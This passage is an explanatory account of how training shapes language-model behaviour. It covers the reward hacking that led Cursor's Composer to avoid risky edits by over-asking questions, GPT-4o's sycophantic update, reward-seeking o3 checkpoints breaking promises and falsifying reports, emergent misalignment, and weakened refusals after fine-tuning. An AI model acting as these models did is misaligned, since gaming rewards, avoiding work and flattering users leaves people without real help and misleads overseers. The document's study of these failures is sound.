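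In the other, subtler case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor could not score every question as a failure, since some requests are ambiguous and a good assistant should ask about them. But the reward never penalized asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits dropped steeply. Staff noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

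This kind of avoidance can also make a product's statistics look better. Suppose users make 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones. They keep 80 of 100 edits. If the model instead answers every risky request with a question, they keep 72 of 80, so the share of edits kept rises from 80% to 90% while users get eight fewer useful edits. Cursor's gain of 2.28% may well be real, but interpreting it requires knowing how many edits each version attempted.

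Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including how the company collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. A programmer who runs a model's code may notice a trick that an automatic grader accepts.

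Cursor's own cases are less reassuring. Users who got a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but the pipeline was discarding those examples. The company found the problem with clarifying questions through its own monitoring, and each question may have seemed reasonable to the user who received it. Live users produce evidence that a simulation can't, but someone still has to keep that evidence and look at the right statistic. Users also can't report problems they haven't discovered, such as a security flaw found three months after they accepted the edit.

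### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through the company's checks. The update was an ordinary release, not part of a live loop like Cursor's.

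The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in how much users' ratings count towards the total reward can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65, and although this margin is small, every update pushes the model towards flattery.

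The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests and in the A/B test. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just added to training as a signal, so a good result was to be expected. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

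The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced the flattery without changing the weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for flattery before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics are good.

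The episode gives Cursor's argument some support, because feedback after the full release helped expose the problem within days. But it also shows that users can reward the fault itself. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Bad code at least sometimes fails visibly, but a person may enjoy hearing that a rash plan is brilliant and rate the reply highly before finding out how the plan turns out.

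### When a model's decisions filter its data

The bank's fraud model never gets data on the payments it blocks, so its outputs shape its later training data. This is a feedback loop, and it can also happen in lending. Suppose a lender approves people only if its model predicts that at least 90% of similar borrowers will repay. It makes 20 trial loans to people with short credit histories, and three default. The model then estimates an 85% repayment rate for the group, so the lender rejects everyone else in it.

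If the true repayment rate is 95%, the lender has been unlucky, since three or more defaults in 20 loans would happen about one time in 13. But without further loans the lender gets no new evidence, so retraining on its own records every night would leave the estimate at 85%. Testing the model on those records would not reveal the error either.

An overly optimistic estimate tends to correct itself. If the true repayment rate is 85% but the first 20 loans suggest 95%, the lender keeps lending, loses money and soon has hundreds of loans that show the real rate. A model that learns from its own decisions can therefore stay too pessimistic much longer than too optimistic. The usual remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the model would reject, and to accept some losses in exchange for the information.

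Composer's clarifying questions had a similar effect. As it made fewer risky edits, Cursor had fewer examples of risky edits that turned out well. A chatbot could also enter a feedback loop if people who dislike flattery stopped using it, because a growing share of its ratings would come from people who enjoy flattery.

### Models that follow the grader

A model can hack its reward through a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without representing anything about how it is graded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a broader tendency they call reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray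 block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave alike. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

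The documents had to describe the two authorities' wishes as conflicting. In early trials, the documents described only one authority's wishes, and models inferred the others' wishes from them. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

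The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it was given any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. They changed how often it was honest only when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty. A company that saw only the 9% figure might wrongly conclude that the model valued keeping its word.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader's style grew during training, while preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets, but results were mixed on the other two. The method also gave sensible results on models with known habits. After outside researchers trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, its average shift towards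 the grader's style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

All the o3 checkpoints came from one run, and none was a released product. The grader in the documents was an automatic checker rather than users. In a loop like Cursor's, a reward-seeking model would presumably pursue whatever is logged as satisfaction, but the study did not test that.

### Why some habits spread

The one-weight example helps explain how a habit can stay rare for a long time and then become common quickly. Training can reinforce a behaviour only when the model produces it, so the average update is small while the behaviour is rare. The average update is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the behaviour appears in half of all responses but only about 0.01 when it appears in 1% of them.

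*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, uses a similar equation borrowed from population genetics. The equation predicts how much a behaviour will spread using two quantities: how common the behaviour is before reinforcement learning, and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Across 318 training runs, the two quantities together predicted the spread better than the starting frequency alone.

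If the reward gap stays constant, the equation implies that a behaviour takes about seven times as long to grow from 1% to 10% of responses as from 10% to 50%. A team that reads 50 responses from each checkpoint has a 61% chance of seeing no example at a checkpoint where the behaviour occurs in 1% of responses. The team could easily miss the behaviour during this long early stage and notice it only when it is already common.

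Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many environments.

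Variety in training tasks favors general strategies partly because it gives narrow tricks fewer chances to earn reward. Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly across 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 1,000 attempts, while a strategy that works everywhere can earn it in all 10,000. With 1,000 kinds of task, the trick gets 10 chances and the general strategy still gets 10,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly finds that enough variety allows reward-seeking to dominate even when it is very rare at the start.

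Varied training normally helps stop a model from relying on narrow tricks, and few sources of tasks are more varied than a large group of real users. If the prediction holds for live feedback, that variety should make habits like the broken tool call less likely to develop, but it should also favour a model that has learned to track the reward itself.

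## Whether new capabilities appear suddenly or gradually

A habit that starts in 1% of responses and then spreads quickly can look sudden to a team that reads only a few checkpoints. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether the same is true of capabilities, such as arithmetic, that large language models have and small ones seem to lack. They call these capabilities emergent, but the word has at least three meanings. It can mean that nobody aimed at the capability individually, that smaller models don't have it, or that nobody could have predicted it. ("Emergent misalignment", in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly, is a separate topic.)

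A capability can have one of these properties without the others:

| Capability | Did designers aim at it individually? | Do smaller or earlier models lack it? | Was it predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, GPT-3 | No | No | Yes, scores rose smoothly with size |
| A search task that needs a minimum number of layers | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the number of layers |
| Hard mathematics problems, 2025–26 | Yes | No | Most forecasters were far too low |

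A regulator who hears that a dangerous capability might "emerge" should therefore ask which meaning the speaker intends. Testing smaller models first helps when an unintended capability grows steadily, but much less when the smaller models score zero.

### The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results. One test covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, with two worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion weights and much higher at that size. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion.

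Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, because scores that stay flat at zero don't show whether a rise will follow. One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

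An ability doesn't always appear at the same model size, though. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not. Better training data may explain the difference.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a task needs L correct steps in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p, the chance of getting the whole task right is roughly p^L. With ten steps:

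| Success on each step | Average number of steps right | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. On 100 questions, the model in the first row has a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero, so it seems to lack the ability. The formula also fits the earlier results, where GPT-3 needed 13 billion weights for three-digit sums but 175 billion for sums with four or five digits.

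Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how performance is measured, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of marking each answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but added many more questions, even the smallest model beat chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they deliberately produced an apparent jump in image networks that improved smoothly at reconstructing pictures. The networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when a picture counted only if its error fell below a cutoff.

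Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models assigned steadily more probability to the correct answers even while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they doubted that the lack of partial credit was the whole explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks with a single answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is itself a cutoff, since a small shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. They claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were probably products of the scoring, not that language models cannot have such abilities. They also acknowledged that their formula wrongly treats errors as independent.

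### Replies to the scoring objection

People usually want the whole task done. Someone who asks an assistant to file a tax return in ten steps has little use for nine correct ones, and a regulator worried about a ten-step cyberattack also cares whether all ten steps succeed. Forecasters can measure the smooth improvement in p, the chance of success on each step, but on long tasks a small error in p greatly changes the predicted chance of finishing. With 100 steps, a p of 0.99 gives 37% success and a p of 0.999 gives 90%.

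Smoother scores can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, criticises the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used in place of multiple-choice marking. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On four-option questions whose right answers are spread evenly, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. The second model scores better, although neither has learned anything about the questions.

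Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that abilities appeared once the loss fell to a tipping point, which was still present when performance was measured with continuous scores. Loss is more useful than the number of weights for finding a threshold, because a small model trained well can have a lower loss than a large one trained badly.

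Some tasks are impossible for small models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. This is a good counterexample to the idea that every jump in performance comes from how the task is scored. The task is artificial, however, and anyone who knows the required number of layers can predict which models will fail.

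Chance can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models of the same size, trained with different random seeds, split into a group that did well and a group that did badly on tests with longer inputs than they had trained on. If 20% of small models, 50% of medium ones and 80% of large ones succeed, the average rises steadily, but a company that trains one model of each size may see a jump at any size, or none.

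The timing within a training run is random too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared models trained from ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Capabilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable moments, when a model learned the attention patterns the task depended on. So on these tasks, average progress across many models can be gradual even when each model improves suddenly.

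### Grokking

Some changes are abrupt even when measured on a continuous score. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then learns to answer them too.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports that small transformers can learn to solve unseen problems long after they have learned their training examples. The networks had about 400,000 weights and were trained on tables of remainder arithmetic. In division modulo 97, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and saw only half of the table. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps, but it made very little progress on the other half before 100,000 steps and needed almost a million to catch up. With larger training sets, the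 delay was shorter.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network had learned to add numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network turns the two numbers, a and b, into angles and adds them, like moving a hand around a clock face. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct. The whole number k determines how many times the numbers wrap around the circle.

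One value of k is not enough to reliably identify the correct answer. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. At k = 35, that wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total is only 0.008, compared with 2 for the correct answer. The network used five values of k. Removing any of them made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better. This is strong evidence that the network computed its answers this way.

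Nanda and colleagues then examined the checkpoints to see when the network had built the mechanism. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised answers. From about 1,400 to 9,400, it built the clock method, while its loss on both old and new sums stayed flat. Between 9,400 and 14,000, it discarded the memorised answers, which had presumably been overriding the better method, and its loss on new sums suddenly fell.

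The network changed methods because of weight decay, a training setting that pulls every weight towards zero. Both methods fit the training sums, but the clock method does so with smaller weights. In these experiments, grokking did not happen without weight decay or a similar constraint. Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, so grokking must have other causes too. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) offers a theory of how long the change takes when training shrinks the weights.

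The scoring objection doesn't explain this jump, because loss is a continuous measure and it still fell abruptly. The preparation was gradual, but it would not have given much warning, because Nanda and colleagues needed the five values of k to measure it, and they got those from the finished network. They also had no general way to predict when the drop would come.

Large language models are a harder case because, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out, most are trained on each piece of text about once, so they have no long period of repeated training on examples they have already learned. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar delay using pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". After accounting for what the model had already been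 exposed to, they found delayed generalisation in all five areas of grammar they tested.

### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change in language models involves in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) traced much of this ability to a mechanism that continues repeated patterns. If "leys" followed "Durs" earlier in a story, the mechanism makes "leys" more likely the next time "Durs" appears.

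This takes two attention heads in different layers. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The first head attaches a record of the previous token to each token. The second, the induction head, finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token. When the current token is "Durs", it finds "leys", whose record contains "Durs", and raises the probability of "leys" as the next token. The method works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

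Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. (An advantage of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.) Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was large enough to cause a bump in the overall loss curve. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

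To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads, which normally need two layers, could form in one. One-layer models, which normally never show the jump, then showed it, and deeper models showed it earlier. Switching off the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning. The researchers ran no such experiment on the large models and had as few as 15 checkpoints for each, so the evidence there is only correlational.

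An abrupt change like this can still be predictable. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) finds that, in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task, the training time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes the time about four times as long.

Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, attribute the supposed emergent abilities behind the jumps in GPT-3's test scores to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. This is plausible because the tests supplied examples in the prompt. But Olsson and colleagues found that models of many sizes ended up with about the same advantage from in-context learning, so induction heads alone can't explain why only the larger models could add.

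### Behaviours nobody demonstrated

Reinforcement learning can teach a model methods that nobody showed it, because the reward may depend only on the result. In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning without first giving it examples of worked reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its responses in the right format. During training, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to re-examine its steps and try other approaches.

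The reward would favour noticing and correcting mistakes because a model that does so solves more problems. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step problem in 35% of attempts. If it learns to notice and correct half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 95% on each step and 60% on the whole problem.

Coding models can learn to write unit tests, short programs that check other code, for the same reason. A model that tests its work submits fewer broken programs, so rewarding correct code also encourages testing. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists writing tests among the things a strong coding agent has to do. It also describes two unwanted habits that the model developed during reinforcement learning. It began to leave long reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

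Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only strengthens ones the model already had. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's base model already wrote passages checking its own work before any reinforcement learning. This supports the view that the training strengthens existing abilities, at least for self-checking.

The usual test of whether training gives a model new problem-solving abilities is to let it attempt each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only strengthens existing abilities, the model's average success rate should rise while its many-attempts score stays flat or falls. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and after training it solves A in 90% and B never. Its average success rate has risen from 5.5% to 45%. But with 500 attempts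 at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

During Composer 2's training, both scores rose on held-out problems and on CursorBench. Cursor's researchers take this as evidence that the model could reach more correct solutions, not just find the familiar ones more often. This is reasonable evidence against the strict version of the second view, but it isn't conclusive, because no practical test would detect a solution that the original model finds once in a million attempts, and that solution would look new after training.

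Whether training creates new abilities or strengthens existing ones matters more to safety testers than to a programmer who makes one request. An ability that works once in a million attempts is useless to the programmer. But if training mostly strengthens abilities the base model already has, testers can look for early signs of a dangerous skill by sampling that model thousands of times.

### Predicting from smaller models

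Developers can predict a model's loss much more reliably than its skills. Wei and colleagues cite scaling laws, which are formulas that relate loss to model size, data and computing power and have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. To forecast skills, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest using continuous scores where possible and much larger tests otherwise. If a model answers 0.1% of questions correctly, a tester needs about 10,000 questions to see ten correct answers.

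Scaling laws predict a model's loss, so predicting its performance on a particular task takes a second step, from loss to performance. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described successfully predicting the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the computing power. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on a reasoning test where larger models had been doing worse, which shows that extrapolating from smaller models can mislead.

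Cursor has more recent evidence that loss can predict the results of reinforcement learning. Its researchers gave a smaller Qwen coding model three different amounts of extra pretraining, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss on code earned more reward. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from three versions of one model, and an average reward could hide a sudden change in a particular skill.

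The research on random seeds suggests a further limit on forecasting. If models of the same size either learn a skill or don't, the best possible forecast for the next model may be the probability that it learns the skill, not a score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still asks whether an ability that improves smoothly on a finer score should count as emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes whether such abilities appear suddenly as contested.

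### Forecasting by date

Forecasting for a given year is harder still, because it also requires predicting how much developers will spend and which methods they will invent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

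Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, and models reached 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a problem on that list, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

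Todd gives two main reasons for the early misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also underestimated how quickly a low score can grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who expects another 2 points each year predicts 12% after four more years. If the score keeps doubling, it reaches 64%. (Doubling obviously can't continue past 100%, so growth has to slow near the top.)

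This record should make people wary of slow forecasts, but it doesn't mean everything arrives early. Many of the largest misses were in mathematics and programming, where the same faster-than-expected progress affected several forecasts at once, so these misses are not independent. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by this point. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

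Forecasters underestimated progress on FrontierMath even though they could see the trend. The capability did not appear from nothing, since models could already solve 40% of the problems nine months before they reached 94%. Forecasts based only on training may also miss gains from tools and from extra computing at the time of use. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, expect developers to find these gains increasingly hard to anticipate.

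## How training for one thing changes others

Training can also change behaviours that the developer was not trying to change. A model uses one set of weights for everything it does, so an update aimed at one behaviour affects any other that depends on the same weights.

Suppose a small model gives each request a carelessness score by adding up the weights of the request's features. It has one weight for requests about code, one for requests about health, and one for users who trust the answer, and all three start at zero. Training then pushes the score for a trusting user's coding request towards 1, which raises the code and trust weights to 0.5 each. A trusting user's health question now scores 0.5, although no training example mentioned health. A sceptical user's health question still scores 0.

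In a large network, behaviours overlap to different degrees. If g_A and g_B are the slopes of the losses for behaviours A and B across all the weights, and η is the step size, a small training step on A changes B's loss by about

ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

If the product g_A · g_B is positive, B improves along with A. If it is negative, B gets worse, as in catastrophic forgetting. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs of this overlap in language models. They trained models on narrow sets of harmful examples and found that the changes in the models' internal activity on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on separate test prompts.

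Some side effects of training are welcome. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work that found that including code in pretraining data improves reasoning in ordinary language. A likely reason is that both coding and reasoning require a model to keep track of several steps.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how a reward for one style of writing changed ChatGPT's vocabulary more widely. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%, mostly in odd metaphors. A few months later, staff noticed that the word was especially common in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so they used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

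The playful instruction explains part of this, but OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for sounding nerdy. When staff compared answers to the same tasks, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures also rose without the instruction, by nearly the same proportion.

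The habit could also spread through the training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for later training, and staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had by then retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5's training had started before staff found the cause. The company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

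OpenAI did not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, so the evidence for transfer is limited to the timing and the pattern of mentions. Transfer is still a convincing explanation. The changes came from OpenAI's own training between releases, and no model learned the habit from users after release.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more worrying side effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

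*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two controls. One paired the same requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone did not seem to be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference was whether the answers implied bad intentions.

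The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better guide to how common the behaviour was. Models with similar overall rates can also differ markedly in what they do wrong, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which measured eight behaviours separately.

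Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Two models became misaligned both times, three did so once, and seven never did. The two that became misaligned both times were among the largest, with more than 200 billion weights. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment in models with 14 to 32 billion weights, so the size at which it appears probably depends on the data and the test.

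### Villains or nearby prompts

Researchers disagree about why the misbehaviour spreads. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment from code to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice did not. Using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers also produced the effect.

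They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can sometimes interpret. One feature responded most to text spoken by morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In their explanation, a model learns many characters from its pretraining text. A villain is more likely than a helpful expert to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the villain character and makes the model more likely to say other things a villain might say.

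In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. When they searched a million web documents for text related to those features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Li and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal representations of test prompts were to those of the training prompts before any harmful training. The closer a test prompt was to the training prompts, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Telling a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern, and they reject the idea that harmful training makes the model switch to such a character. The form of the data also mattered. When they rewrote advice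 as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

The correlation compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so it is less precise than it sounds. The two explanations may be compatible, because a model could have learned a villainous persona that some prompts bring out much more than others. The persona experiments show that changing certain features changes the behaviour, while the distance results help predict where the behaviour will appear.

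### How far it can be reversed

The damage looked easy to repair at first. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. When they used a similar amount of correct health advice instead, the score fell to 0.5%, so good behaviour also spread from one subject to another.

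In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a single 14-billion-weight model alternately on good and bad financial advice. Misalignment almost vanished within 40 good examples and did not return when they resumed training on bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. At least part of the apparent recovery therefore came from a difference in style.

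Standard questions can also fail to reveal remaining misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up a fifth of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the same questions came in a format that resembled the coding examples. Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code worked much better, but the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in that format, while the original model gave none.

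One of the original controls, training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, had a similar problem. GPT-4.1, a related model, seemed well behaved after this training, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned a class.

A developer may be able to stop training before misalignment appears. In five of the seven runs where misalignment emerged, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. To find such a checkpoint, a developer has to test for misalignment throughout training, including on subjects the training data do not cover.

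### When ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning on bad examples, but harmless examples can also weaken a model's safety training. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own material, and the new version may comply with dangerous requests that the original refused.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how benign fine-tuning affected refusal in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. One Llama model originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. The versions weakened by lightweight fine-tuning complied with 34% to 59%, and retraining all the model's weights raised compliance to as much as 84%.

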